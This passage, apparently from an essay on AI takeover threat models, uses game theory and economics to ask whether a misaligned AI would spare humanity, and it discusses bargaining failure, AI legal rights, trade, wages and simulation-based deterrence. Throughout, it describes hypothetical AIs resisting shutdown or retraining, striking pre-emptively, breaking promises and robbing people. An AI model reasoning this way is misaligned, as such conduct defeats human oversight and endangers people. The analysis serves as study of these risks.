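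These two effects oppose each other, and it is hard to say in general which is stronger. An AI that acted early, while it still relied on human workers, would have a strong reason to avoid mass death. An AI that already had its own factories but still faced organized resistance might be the most dangerous.

Greenblatt thinks a takeover is much more likely to kill a large number of people than to kill everyone. This is reasonable, because an AI that has defeated all organized resistance gains little by hunting down the last survivors. He also notes that measures that fail to prevent an eventual takeover could still reduce deaths along the way.

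### Why the two sides might not make a deal

If people and a misaligned AI would both lose so much by fighting, both should want to avoid it. The political scientist James Fearon examined the same puzzle about states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He argues that as long as both sides lose something by fighting, there is always some agreement that both would prefer to war.

Suppose side A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cost the two sides *c*ₐ and *c*ᵦ, measured as shares of what they are fighting over. Both sides prefer peace if A gets a share *x* such that

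*p − c*ₐ *< x < p + c*ᵦ

If each side has an even chance of winning and the war would destroy 20 percent of the resources, each can expect 40 percent from fighting. Any division that gives each side more than 40 percent is better for both than war.

Fearon thinks rational leaders can still fail to reach such an agreement for two main reasons. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that it has reason to hide or exaggerate. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. If Japan had announced that its army was better than Russia thought, the Russians would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining the war plan would have made the plan less likely to work. A misaligned AI would have the same difficulty if it wanted to show people how strong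 it was without showing them how to stop it.

The other reason is a commitment problem, where both sides want an agreement but at least one would later have an incentive to break it. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight. But each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and there is no sheriff, so neither can trust a promise of peace. Threatening to stop cooperating if the other attacks won't help, because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

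Changes in power also create commitment problems. Suppose people and an AI are dividing something worth 1 each year, and people value each year's share at 90 percent of the previous year's, so having all of it every year is worth 10 to them. A fight would do people damage worth 1, and the winner would keep everything afterwards. The AI has a 20 percent chance of winning a fight this year, but an 80 percent chance from next year on.

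Next year, people could expect only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 from fighting. They would therefore accept a tenth of each year's value, and the AI would demand the rest. Even if the AI let them have everything this year, waiting would be worth only 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 to them. Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, so they attack.

Both sides would do better if the AI could bind itself to leave people three quarters every year. That would be worth 7.5 to people, and if the AI discounts the future as they do, the remaining quarter would be worth more to it than its 20 percent chance of winning. But once the AI is stronger, nothing forces it to keep the promise.

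Fearon argues that the weakening side in this situation fights because it expects to have to accept a bad peace later. It doesn't have to fear a future attack or think its rival is especially greedy. In 1914, Germany's leaders worried about Russia's growing military power, and no one could have enforced a Russian promise to behave moderately in the Balkans. Fearon thinks this made them more willing to risk war, but he doubts that it caused the war by itself.

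People might therefore try to shut down an AI because it was becoming stronger, even if it had done nothing wrong. An AI that expected this would have a reason to attack first. Neither side would have to want the other's destruction for its own sake.

### Salib and Goldstein's model

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein apply this reasoning to conflict between people and AIs. They consider AIs that are misaligned, can reason strategically and are powerful enough to have some chance of beating humanity, but would run serious risks by fighting.

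Under current law, such an AI is the property of the company that developed it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 percent. The AI can't pursue its goals if the company shuts it down or reprograms it, so it has a reason to resist. The government would probably help the company. Salib and Goldstein represent the choice with the following payoffs, listing the AI's first and humanity's second.

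| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. "Attack" includes any action, such as retraining the AI, that would permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals. Threatening to punish the AI for attacking doesn't deter it, because it already expects people to shut it down.

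Salib and Goldstein then ask whether legal rights could change the outcome. Suppose the law forbade people to delete an AI or change its goals, but still let them make it work for them. If the AI obeys, it now gets 1,500 and people get 3,500, so it no longer gains by rebelling. But this result depends heavily on the numbers. People will choose this arrangement over leaving the AI alone only if they get more than 3,000, and the AI will obey only if it gets more than 1,000. If the total were 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division could meet both conditions. The AI might also doubt that people would keep respecting rights that reduced their profits.

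Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage. A contract not to destroy each other would be worthless, because after a successful attack there might be no courts left and nobody to sue. But courts could enforce small contracts, such as one for an AI to develop a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a surprise attack, so peace becomes the better choice.

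Fearon's gunslingers would still rather kill each other by stealth, which is why this only appears to conflict with his claim that repetition can't help them. In Salib and Goldstein's model, future trade is worth more than victory, so neither side wants to attack by surprise as long as it expects the other to keep trading. The proposal therefore depends on trade with people being worth that much to an AI.

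The AI also has to be patient to prefer trade. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges were needed. But if the AI is impatient enough, no number of exchanges is sufficient. If it discounts each exchange by a fraction *r* compared with the one before, an endless series is worth *3 ÷ r*, which is more than 5,000 only if *r* is below 0.06 percent. With one exchange a day, the AI could discount the future by almost 20 percent a year and still prefer trade, but with one a month, it would prefer to attack at any rate above about 0.7 percent a year.

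Even when trade is worth more than victory, each side should attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein think giving AIs legal rights would help by signaling that people intend to cooperate. Fearon thinks that when only a few states are involved, they can easily solve this kind of problem by communicating. But that assumes each side knows what the other wants, and people might not know what a misaligned AI wants.

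Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make it more plausible that shared economic interests can prevent conflict, but they provide less evidence about an AI that could win a conflict with little loss and replace its trading partners with machines.

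Salib and Goldstein believe theirs is the first formal model of competition between people and AIs of this kind, and *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a forum post on the same subject, describes it as a notable exception in a field with almost no such models. Their model treats all people as one player and all AIs as another, so it leaves out the race between AIs and conflict among people. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, another forum post, uses Fearon's two explanations to argue that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war over advanced AI.

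The AI in the model also has no concern for people. Salib and Goldstein write that if the first AIs that people consider giving rights to are powerful enough to win at almost no risk and gain nothing from trade, "we are dead either way." That would be true if the AI were indifferent and had a use for people's resources. But an AI that powerful would have little to fear from people, so if it were patient and had no rivals, even a tiny concern for them could be enough to save them.

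### Whether a gradual rise in AI power would help

Some people expect AIs to become powerful gradually, and think this would make compromise more likely. An AI that is only slightly stronger than before usually can't take over the world, and it might lose everything if it tried and failed. It may do better by earning money legally and making deals. If there are many AIs, they may also want to uphold property rights, because an AI that helps rob people could later be robbed itself.

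Fearon's model supports part of this view. In the example above, people attacked because the AI's chance of winning jumped from 20 to 80 percent in a year. If the chance instead rose each year by no more than about one percentage point plus a ninth of its current level, the AI could always offer people enough that year to make waiting at least as good as fighting. At the fastest such pace, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 11 years.

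The AI could also slow its own rise to avoid a fight. Fearon describes how European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains, which reduced the rivals' incentive to attack before it was too late. In the same way, an AI might accept limits on its computing power or let people inspect it. Salib and Goldstein would make AIs' legal rights conditional on similar duties, such as not improving their own capabilities without human oversight. They also oppose giving AIs a right to copy themselves freely or to keep their activities private, because either right could upset the balance of power or make it harder to judge.

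However, a gradual rise makes the transition peaceful but doesn't make people secure. In the example, people end up with a tenth of each year's value whether the AI takes one year or 11 to reach an 80 percent chance of winning, as long as there is no war. They get that tenth only because they might still win a war. If the AI's chance reached 100 percent, it could take everything, and people would gain nothing by resisting. A misaligned AI might therefore obey the law for years while it waited for that moment. A group of AIs could also respect one another's property but agree to divide up everything people owned.

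Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could preserve the balance by developing better defenses. Even an unreliable way to switch AIs off would make an attack riskier. So would a system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which might harm AIs much more than people. These defenses could deter an AI that wasn't sure of winning, but if it won anyway, it would have more reason to fear the survivors for as long as they could still use the defenses. An AI with a concern of one millionth would spare people who had a one in a billion chance of ruining its plans, but not people who had a one in a thousand chance, unless it could disarm them first.

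## Whether humans could pay their way by trade

An AI with no concern for people might still keep them alive if it gained from trading with them. That gain is the payment in the rule *concern + payment > cost share + threat*. People who hope for such a gain often appeal to comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817. It is the principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything.

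### Hotdogs and buns

In *The Sun is big*, Yudkowsky explains the principle with two imaginary countries. Freedonia makes 10 hotdogs in 6 hours and 15 buns in 4 hours. Sylvania takes 10 hours to make either batch. Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns, so Freedonia trades Sylvania 30 buns for 15 hotdogs.

| | Hours without trade | Hours with trade | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 18 for 30 hotdogs + 8 for 30 buns = 26 | 9 for 15 hotdogs + 16 for 60 buns = 25 | 1 |
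| Sylvania | 30 for 30 hotdogs + 20 for 30 buns = 50 | 45 for 45 hotdogs | 5 |

His totals are correct. Freedonia gives up 2.25 buns for every hotdog it makes, while Sylvania gives up only 1.5, so both countries gain from trading at any rate between those two. Here a hotdog trades for two buns.

The theorem shows that trade can leave each side better off than it would be alone. As Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* points out, the theorem doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gains. It also doesn't guarantee that the weaker side gets enough to live on, as Charles Dillon notes in *On comparative advantage and AGI*.

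The theorem also assumes that both sides survive and keep their land. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a forum post, adds that each side must be free to refuse the trade and live on its own. In Ricardo's example, England and Portugal trade cloth and wine. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal instead, he would still want each country to do the work it was relatively best at, but the Portuguese might be much worse off than before.

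### When taking the land pays more

Suppose Sylvania's land supplies 100 units of energy, and its people need all of it to stay alive. If Freedonia drove them out, it could use the energy to run labor-saving machines for its own people. It would lose the hour it now saves by trading, or four hours if it had bargained so hard that Sylvania gained nothing.

| Energy a machine needs to replace one hour of Freedonian work | Hours Freedonia saves with the land | What pays Freedonia better |
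|---|---|---|
| 200 units | 0.5 | Trade |
| 100 units | 1 | Equal, at two buns a hotdog |
| 25 units | 4 | Taking the land, unless it bargains as hard as possible |
| 10 units | 10 | Taking the land |

Sylvania's workers are equally productive in every row. Only Freedonia's machines improve, and that is enough to make trade the worse choice.

Conquest takes work too, but only once, while the land saves Freedonia labor on every batch. In the last row, Freedonia saves nine hours per batch by taking the land instead of trading. If conquest took 100 hours, Freedonia would come out ahead after 12 batches.

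Freedonia might also take the land and force Sylvania's people to work. It would then keep them alive only if their work was worth more to it than the energy they used.

### What happened to horses

For a long time, horses kept their jobs as technology improved. *Learning more from horse employment history*, another forum post, notes that a horse could pull about 50 times as much in a canal boat as in a cart. People expected canals to reduce the need for horses, but cheaper transport led them to ship far more goods. Railways then took most of the long-distance coaches' business. Between Liverpool and Manchester, 29 coaches ran daily in early 1830 and one in 1833. But people and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

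The internal combustion engine eventually did almost everything a horse could do. American farms had more than 24 million horses and mules in 1910, according to *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*. The number rose to almost 26 million in 1920, then fell 87 percent to fewer than 3.4 million in 1958. Farmers also used their remaining horse-drawn machines less. The average one covered less than half the acreage in 1956 that it had in 1941, according to Csorba's *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*.

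Horses still had a comparative advantage. In the example from *Learning more from horse employment history*, a horse can plow one acre a day or haul a ton of goods five miles. A tractor can plow five acres or haul a ton 50 miles. A farmer with three acres to plow does best to have the horse plow one, which frees the tractor to haul a ton ten miles farther. But if that extra hauling earns less than the horse's upkeep costs, the farmer is better off without the horse.

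One reader asked why a horse's work would lose value faster than its feed, since tractors made feed cheaper too. The price of hay did fall by half between 1910 and 1930. The post's author replied that stabling, veterinary care and the farmer's time had probably not become much cheaper. He conceded that this weakens the comparison with people, because advanced AI might make everything people need cheaper.

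Slaughter also wasn't the main cause of the fall in numbers. The post quotes Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape*, which found that 314,000 horses and mules disappeared from American farms in 1940, but federally inspected plants slaughtered only 19,000 of them. Many farmers kept their old animals out of fondness. So farmers' concern protected horses whose work no longer covered the cost of keeping them, but it didn't give farmers a reason to breed more.

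*AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people are unlikely to end up like the horses that tractors replaced, because people and AIs are far from perfect substitutes and so can specialize and trade, and because the people who own AIs will spend part of their new wealth on things other people make. The first reason may hold for the AIs of the next few years, but tractors were also poor substitutes for horses at first. The second depends on people owning the AIs, and they would no longer own them after a takeover.

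### Ants and better trading partners

*We Don't Trade with Ants* (Katja Grace, 2023) disputes the common claim that an AI would no more trade with us than we trade with ants. It argues that ants could do plenty of work that would be useful to us, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops or carrying glue to a crack in a wall. We don't trade with them because we can't tell them what we want, and they may be unable to remember a bargain and keep it. AIs and people can talk to each other, so they wouldn't have this problem.

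She estimates that a million ants eat two kilograms of food a day, which would cost about $3 as sugar, and guesses that $5 would be enough to draw them away from foraging. She thinks they could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria in exchange. A human cleaner at the $35 an hour she cites would earn $5 in under nine minutes, so the ants would cost less only if sweeping takes longer than that, though they would have a much clearer advantage for work inside a pipe.

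Even a creature with no skills can offer to get out of the way. If ants could understand an offer of honey in exchange for leaving the house, both sides would gain from the trade. People could make an AI a similar offer by agreeing not to obstruct it. But the AI would benefit from that offer only while people could obstruct it, so the offer gives it no reason to spare them once they can't.

Grace concedes that the comparison also fails because ants can do many things we can't, while AIs may eventually do everything people can. She expects people to remain useful in small ways for a while after AIs become powerful. Her argument therefore shows that an AI could trade with people, but not that people would have enough to sell.

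Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* partly in reply to her. He argues that a capable enough AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into better trading partners, or into drones it doesn't have to pay. He compares people to cows, which we keep partly because we can't yet turn their matter into anything more useful. He expects there may be far fewer cows if we learn to grow meat in laboratories.

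Soares's argument is stronger when applied to the energy people need than to the atoms they are made of, because an AI could build a drone from rock. If the energy that keeps one person alive could run several machines that each do that person's work, an indifferent AI would prefer the machines.

### Wages when computers can do all work

In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin suggest reading a model by Pascual Restrepo as a formal version of the ants argument. Even a superintelligence has a limited amount of computing power at any moment, so it gives something up whenever it does a job a person could have done.

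Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computers can do every kind of work, including physical work through machines, and that total computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs more of to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. Producing food and energy might be bottleneck work, while hospitality and the arts might be supplementary.

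In his model, computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work, and people don't keep any of it through comparative advantage. Suppose people did all the farming and computers did everything else. The computers' output would keep growing while the food supply stayed the same, until the food shortage limited the whole economy. The economy would do better if computers farmed too.

If all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

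*output = A × (Q + H)*

*Q* is the total computing power, *H* is the computing power needed to replace everyone's work, and *A* is the output per unit of computing power. A worker earns the value of the computing power that would do the same job. People doing supplementary work earn less than that, because otherwise it would be worth giving their jobs to computers.

Labor's share of income is at most *H ÷ (Q + H)*, which falls toward zero as *Q* grows. Restrepo uses estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all computers together might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. Even at the higher brain estimate, the labor of eight billion people would then earn less than one part in 10²⁶ of all income.

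But a tiny share of an enormous economy can still be a good wage. Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as before such AI existed. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people do today, they would produce as much as they used to earn. If they earned less than that in the AI economy, their move would raise total output. A competitive market would already have made any such change, so they must earn at least that much.

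This proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Restrepo acknowledges that it fails if production also needs other scarce inputs, such as land and energy, because the zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for them. So his result doesn't guarantee that people could afford to live if AIs bid up the price of what they need. He thinks the danger is limited because AI would also help increase the supply of land and energy.

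### Food, land and energy

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* is much less hopeful. Its author, Matthew Barnett, starts with a standard model of production:

*output = A × labor^a × capital^b × land^c*, where *a + b + c = 1*

Here *A* stands for technology. AIs that can do any job count as extra labor, and they can multiply along with capital, but land is fixed. Suppose labor and capital both grow a millionfold and land's share, *c*, is 10 percent. If technology stays the same, wages fall to about a quarter of their earlier level, and technology would have to become four times as good to restore them.

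Wages do much worse when you measure them by the land they could rent. In this model,

*wage ÷ rent = (a ÷ c) × (land ÷ labor)*

If labor grows a millionfold, a day's wage rents a millionth as much land as before. Better technology doesn't change this, because it raises wages and rents equally. It could help people grow more food on each hectare, but not a million times more, since good crops already store around 1 percent of the sunlight that falls on them.

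In a world without AI, wages can't stay below what people need to live on, because workers would die and the remaining ones would earn more. Barnett points out that AI removes this floor, because AIs could keep working at a wage that paid for their electricity but not for anyone's food. He guesses that human wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. He expects technological progress to protect wages for a time, but not forever, because it has physical limits.

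If energy were the main scarce resource, a person's work might be worth about as much as the energy a computer would need to do it. For a rough calculation, suppose someone needs 10 kilowatts to live and works 2,000 hours a year. Each hour of work then has to cover about 44 kilowatt-hours. AI chips perform very roughly a trillion operations a second for each watt. If a computer needs as many operations as a brain to do the same job, it would use 1 kilowatt at Restrepo's lower estimate for the brain and 1,000 kilowatts at the higher one. The person's work would therefore be worth about 2 percent of the energy they need at the lower estimate, and about 23 times what they need at the higher one, though that surplus would be gone once chips became 23 times more efficient.

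The same figures support Yudkowsky's claim that people are unlikely to use Earth's sunlight to make more of what a superintelligence values than it could make itself. Earth receives about 21 million watts of sunlight per person. If collectors turned a fifth of that share into electricity, today's chips could use it to do the work of about 18 people, even at the higher brain estimate. So people might briefly earn enough to pay for a shelter, but their labor wouldn't pay for all of Earth's sunlight.

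In Restrepo's model, competitive wages give people everything their work adds, so the owners of the computers would earn the same if nobody else existed. Restrepo writes that "we would not be missed." But a dominant AI could pay people less than their work adds, so it would gain by keeping them alive as long as they produced more than they needed to live on. Supplementary jobs, such as waiting tables or playing music, offer little extra protection, because people want humans to do them for reasons that an indifferent AI wouldn't share.

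### Living on property

People wouldn't have to sell their labor if they could live on what they own. Restrepo notes that even if wages fell, people's total income from work, land and scarce resources other than computing power would still rise, because "we own these other factors just as we own labor."

Humans could support themselves by owning even a small share of the economy. If they kept 1 percent of an economy that used the Sun's whole output, each of the eight billion people would have nearly 50 billion times the 10 kilowatts they need. But AIs would need a reason to let them keep that share.

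In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson compares living among very capable AIs to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they need their neighbors to respect their property more than they need them to share their values. Hanson thinks people could have a long and prosperous future if AIs kept the peace with us through the same law they used among themselves. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that modest savings could support many descendants if property rights were secure. Horses, by contrast, had no savings, and most couldn't earn enough to live on.

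In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, Grace looks for reasons Hanson's idea might work, though she at first found it unlikely. She describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with anyone a smaller group tries to dominate. An AI that wanted to rob people would have to persuade most of the powerful agents to join in at once, and any of them might report it. One successful robbery would also make it easier to organize others, including robberies of AIs.

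Suppose ten equally powerful AIs own 99 percent of everything and people own the other 1 percent. If the AIs robbed people and split the proceeds, each would gain 0.1 percent of the total. But each already has 9.9 percent, so it would be better off refusing if joining in raised its chance of losing everything by more than about one percentage point. If people owned only a billionth of the total, an added risk of about one in a billion would be enough to make refusing the better choice. So a small human share may be safer than a large one, as long as robbing people puts the AIs' own property at some risk.

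The fact that people don't rob the elderly isn't a strong argument that law protects them, because sympathy could explain it just as well. Grace thinks a better test is how societies treat groups that few people sympathize with, such as criminals and hated minorities. She believes law usually protects even these groups to some extent, but says she hasn't studied this closely.

Grace recognizes that AIs could still agree to rob only people. If the line between humans and AIs is obvious, every AI can expect the others to be on the same side of it, and robbing people needn't suggest that any AI will be next. The added risk in the example could then be close to zero, so even a tiny gain would make the robbery worthwhile. Grace and Hanson therefore both want people and AIs to share institutions and have many ties with each other. Grace adds that people would be safer if there were many kinds of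 AI and many mixtures of human and machine, so that nobody could easily say where the line was.

None of this would help if a single AI were stronger than everyone else combined, because nobody could enforce the law against it. People might try to get such an AI to promise them property while it was still weak enough to shut down. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from Yudkowsky and Soares' *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to buying a used car from someone who knows much more about cars than you do. How much you should pay depends on how likely you think the car is to work, but a seller who knows you can't tell has every reason to sell you a broken one. In the same way, an AI gains nothing by being trustworthy if people would trust it anyway.

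Superintelligences might avoid this problem among themselves by inspecting one another's thinking. Yudkowsky and Soares's institute designed a simple program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate too. Two FairBots cooperate even if they're written in different programming languages. People couldn't examine a superintelligence this way, so it might make agreements with other AIs that it would never need to make with us.

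FairBot shows that such agreements are possible between simple programs that can read each other's code. It is much weaker evidence that they are possible between AIs as complicated as today's, whose developers can't fully explain their behavior. If AIs found one another equally hard to read, they would depend more on public laws and precedents. People's property would then be safer, because an AI that helped to take it would have more reason to fear losing its own.

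## Whether outsiders could pay for human survival

An AI that gained nothing from people themselves might still spare them if someone else rewarded it for doing so. The reward would count as payment in the rule, as gains from trade do, but people wouldn't need anything to trade. After a takeover nobody on Earth could make such an offer, so writers have considered offers from civilizations that simulate the AI, aliens it meets later, and agents it will never meet.

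### From a threat to an offer

Rolf Nelson proposed an early version in 2007. People who had built a friendly AI would use it to simulate rogue AIs, and would end the simulation of any that harmed people. A real rogue AI couldn't be sure it wasn't simulated, so it might behave well to be safe. *Message to Any Future AI*, a paper addressed to AIs that don't exist yet, builds on Nelson's idea. It argues that the AI reading it is probably in a simulation that tests its benevolence, perhaps with several simulations nested inside one another.

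In *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson noted that the philosopher Adam Elga had described a similar case in 2004, with a human villain. Dr. Evil learns that his enemies have made an exact duplicate of him and will torture it unless it surrenders, and he can't tell whether he is the duplicate. Elga concluded that a rational Dr. Evil should surrender, but was "not entirely comfortable" with that conclusion. Nelson suspected that Elga wouldn't surrender in Dr. Evil's place.

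In a post earlier that month, Nelson listed six ways his plan could fail. An AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations, or reject the idea through faulty reasoning. Its developers might program it to assume that its world is real, or it might evolve that assumption because it was useful. It might respond by making many simulated copies of itself. Or it might want only things outside any simulation, or be determined never to let anyone manipulate it. Nelson thought the plan had a small but non-negligible chance of working.

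An AI that thinks it may be in a simulation has a reason to do what it thinks the simulators want, even if no simulators exist. Nick Bostrom called this "anthropic capture" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

One weakness of Nelson's plan was that it relied on a threat. An agent that gives in to threats gives others a reason to threaten it, so a clever AI might adopt a policy of ignoring threats. Soares used this argument against plans to punish simulated AIs. The argument is weaker against a plan that leaves the AI better off than if nobody had simulated it.

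### Ten planets for one

David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) proposes a plan of that kind. It assumes that some human civilization builds a superintelligence that does what people want and goes on to control a large part of the universe. That civilization then does the following:

1. It runs many simulations of societies that are about to build advanced AI. They are good enough that a young AI that has just taken over can't tell them from reality.
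2. When a misaligned AI takes over in a simulation, the simulators watch what it does.
3. To pass the test, the AI must stop anyone from building a dangerous rival, but otherwise leave people unharmed. It must then change its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes clever enough to work out whether its world is real.
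4. If the AI passes, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. It may use them as it likes, within limits such as not torturing anyone.
5. If the AI harms people, or first tries to find out whether it is in a simulation, the simulators stop it. The most it can then expect is a computer to run on.

An AI that takes over the real world faces the same choice and can't tell which world it is in. Suppose it wants as many paperclips as possible, so that ten planets are worth ten times as much to it as one. Let *p* be the probability it gives to being in one of these simulations. If it spares people, it gains ten planets if it is simulated and gives up one, Earth, if it isn't. It should therefore spare them if

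*10p > 1 − p*, which means *p > 1/11*

If the AI thought there was a 20 percent chance that it was in a simulation, it would expect to gain 1.2 planets by sparing people. More generally, if an AI gives up *c* by sparing people and the simulators would give it *g* in return, sparing them is worthwhile only if the probability *p* that it is in a simulation is greater than *c ÷ (c + g)*. The AI can start expanding into space once it has changed its code. It may eventually become certain that its world is real, but by then it can no longer harm the people on Earth.

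The value of *p* depends on how often civilizations like ours succeed. Suppose that a fraction *q* of them succeed and run *n* simulations each, and that a misaligned AI takes over in all the others. Then

*p = qn ÷ (qn + 1 − q)*

If 10 percent succeed and each runs one simulation, *p* is 10 percent, just above the threshold. If each runs a hundred, *p* is about 92 percent.

But an AI that only counts planets across all these worlds cares about the total reward, not how many simulations it is divided among. It spares people if *q × n × g* is greater than *(1 − q) × c*, so a hundred simulations with a reward of ten planets each are worth the same to it as one with a reward of a thousand. Soares argued in the comments that the simulations are therefore unnecessary to the proposal, and that everything depends on how much the surviving civilizations give. Matolcsi mostly agrees if the AI is an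 ideal reasoner. He says that his plan is basically acausal trade, in which agents that can never communicate help each other because each predicts what the other will do. He keeps the simulations because a young AI might not be an ideal reasoner, and might be swayed more by the thought that it is probably in a simulation than by a bargain with another world.

The proposal has several other requirements. The simulations have to be convincing, though Matolcsi suggests that a civilization with so many resources could let life evolve on real planets under a fake sky if necessary. The AI has to take the argument seriously enough to give up a planet it can see in exchange for ten it can't. It also has to know how to bind itself and its successors, which means solving its own version of the alignment problem. Finally, it has to want something the simulators are willing to provide. Matolcsi wouldn't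 give ten planets to an AI that would commit atrocities on them, though he would look for a substitute that it valued as much.

Outsiders can more easily give an AI a reason to spare humans if its wants are limited. If it mainly wants to survive, one more planet in the real world is worth very little to it, but if it is in a simulation, its survival depends on the simulators.

### How many branches survive

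Soares doubts that there would be enough successful civilizations to pay for human survival. He has in mind civilizations in other branches of the quantum multiverse. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world splits into branches whenever a quantum event could go more than one way, and each outcome happens in some branch.

Someone who thinks people have a 20 percent chance of aligning AI may be 80 percent sure that people fail in nearly all the branches that split off from now, and 20 percent sure that they succeed in nearly all of them. This is different from expecting them to succeed in 20 percent of the branches. If an AI does take over, people probably fail in nearly all the branches, and hardly any branches contain people who could offer resources in exchange for human survival.

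Suppose that success would have taken 75 quantum coincidences, each with even odds. The fraction of branches that succeed is then

*(1/2)⁷⁵ ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻²³*

If the survivors could reach four billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each, they would have 4 × 10²⁰ stars to offer. An AI that weighs each branch by its probability would value all of them at about a hundredth of a star in its own branch. Even 10²³ stars, the top of Ord's range, would be worth fewer than three stars in the AI's branch.

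A hundredth of a star is over 20 million times the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth, so even these very rare survivors could compensate the AI for Earth's sunlight. They couldn't compensate it for the delay, because a patient AI that waits a month loses about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of everything it could reach, a loss of six billion stars in this example. The table shows what share of their resources the survivors would need to give the AI to make up for that loss.

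| Fraction of branches that succeed | Payment for a month's delay | Payment for a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 in a million | 0.0015 percent | 0.018 percent |
| 1 in a billion | 1.5 percent | 18 percent |
| 1 in 10 billion | 15 percent | More than they have |
| 75 coincidences | About 600 billion times what they have | About 7 trillion times what they have |

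Matolcsi thinks it would be quite easy to get people to give around one ten-millionth of their resources. That would be enough for a month's delay if more than about one branch in 6,700 succeeded, and for a year's delay if more than about one in 550 did. He says the survivors could give more if they found that success had been unlikely, but the table shows how quickly the required share grows beyond what they could give.

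He also argues, contrary to Soares, that the payers could come from any civilization similar enough to ours that its people would think of the same plan, not just from branches that split off today. Even a civilization whose history diverged from ours 200 years ago could qualify. He thinks even recent history is too chaotic for the odds to be so extreme. For example, a nuclear attack on Taiwan could halt chip development and give people more time.

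One commenter tested Soares's figure of 2.6 × 10⁻²³ against Soares's own career. Soares's birth depended on quantum chance a few decades ago. If his work reduces the chance of a takeover by only one in ten billion, then a small amount of luck since that time can change the outcome by at least that much, which is vastly more than his figure. The commenter called the argument rough and admitted that such a low rate of success would still make a trade difficult.

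Soares replied that he had never meant 75 coincidences as an estimate. He had chosen the number because it is roughly where survivors can no longer buy a single star. He agreed that 75 would very likely be enough if they could start 50 years ago, since they could change which people were born. His best guess was that they wouldn't be enough if they started now, assuming Earth is doomed.

There may be almost no survivors whose history split from ours last year, though any who exist would remember us and want to save us. Survivors may be much more common in histories that split from ours a century ago, but they never knew us and would have a huge number of other lost populations to save. Soares added that they would struggle to tell which lost populations had existed and which merely could have.

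Soares later withdrew that last point. Matolcsi had proposed a bet, to be judged by a panel, and while they were working out the terms he persuaded Soares that the survivors didn't have to guess whom to save. They could wait until some species in their own region of space was about to launch a misaligned AI, and make their offer to that AI. Other AIs couldn't rule out being in the same position, so they would have a reason to accept too. This settles whom to save, but it doesn't make successful civilizations any more common.

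### What the payers know and what they want

Soares also objected that the survivors wouldn't know what to pay with. One AI might want paperclips and another might want giant gold obelisks, so payments would have to cover everything an AI might want. Matolcsi replies that this objection doesn't apply to his simulations, because the simulators can examine the AI in front of them and give it what it wants.

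The objection does apply if the payers run no simulations and only make predictions about AIs in other worlds. Matolcsi thinks the payments would still balance, though he says he may have this argument wrong. If one AI in a hundred wants obelisks, the payers put a hundredth of their payments into obelisks, and only a hundredth of the AIs need to be paid in obelisks. This requires the payers to know roughly how common each goal is, which he thinks they could learn by simulating how such AIs arise.

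The AI also has to guess what the simulators want. Soares saw no particular reason to expect them to reward kindness to people. Matolcsi replies that an AI would ask who would bother to simulate Earth at this exact moment, and that descendants of the people who lived through it are an obvious candidate. He concedes that an AI might think of so many possible simulators that it ignores them all.

A misaligned AI that had won could also run simulations, and reward young AIs for pursuing their own goals and ignoring people. One commenter argued that if people rarely win, such AIs would have far more resources than the human survivors and could easily outdo them. Matolcsi replied that the simulations take few resources and the rewards take many. An AI that values planets only by their number won't give up more than one planet to gain one, but some people would give up ten to save Earth. This reply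 is good if the rival AIs value planets in this way, but it fails if some of them care about Earth in particular.
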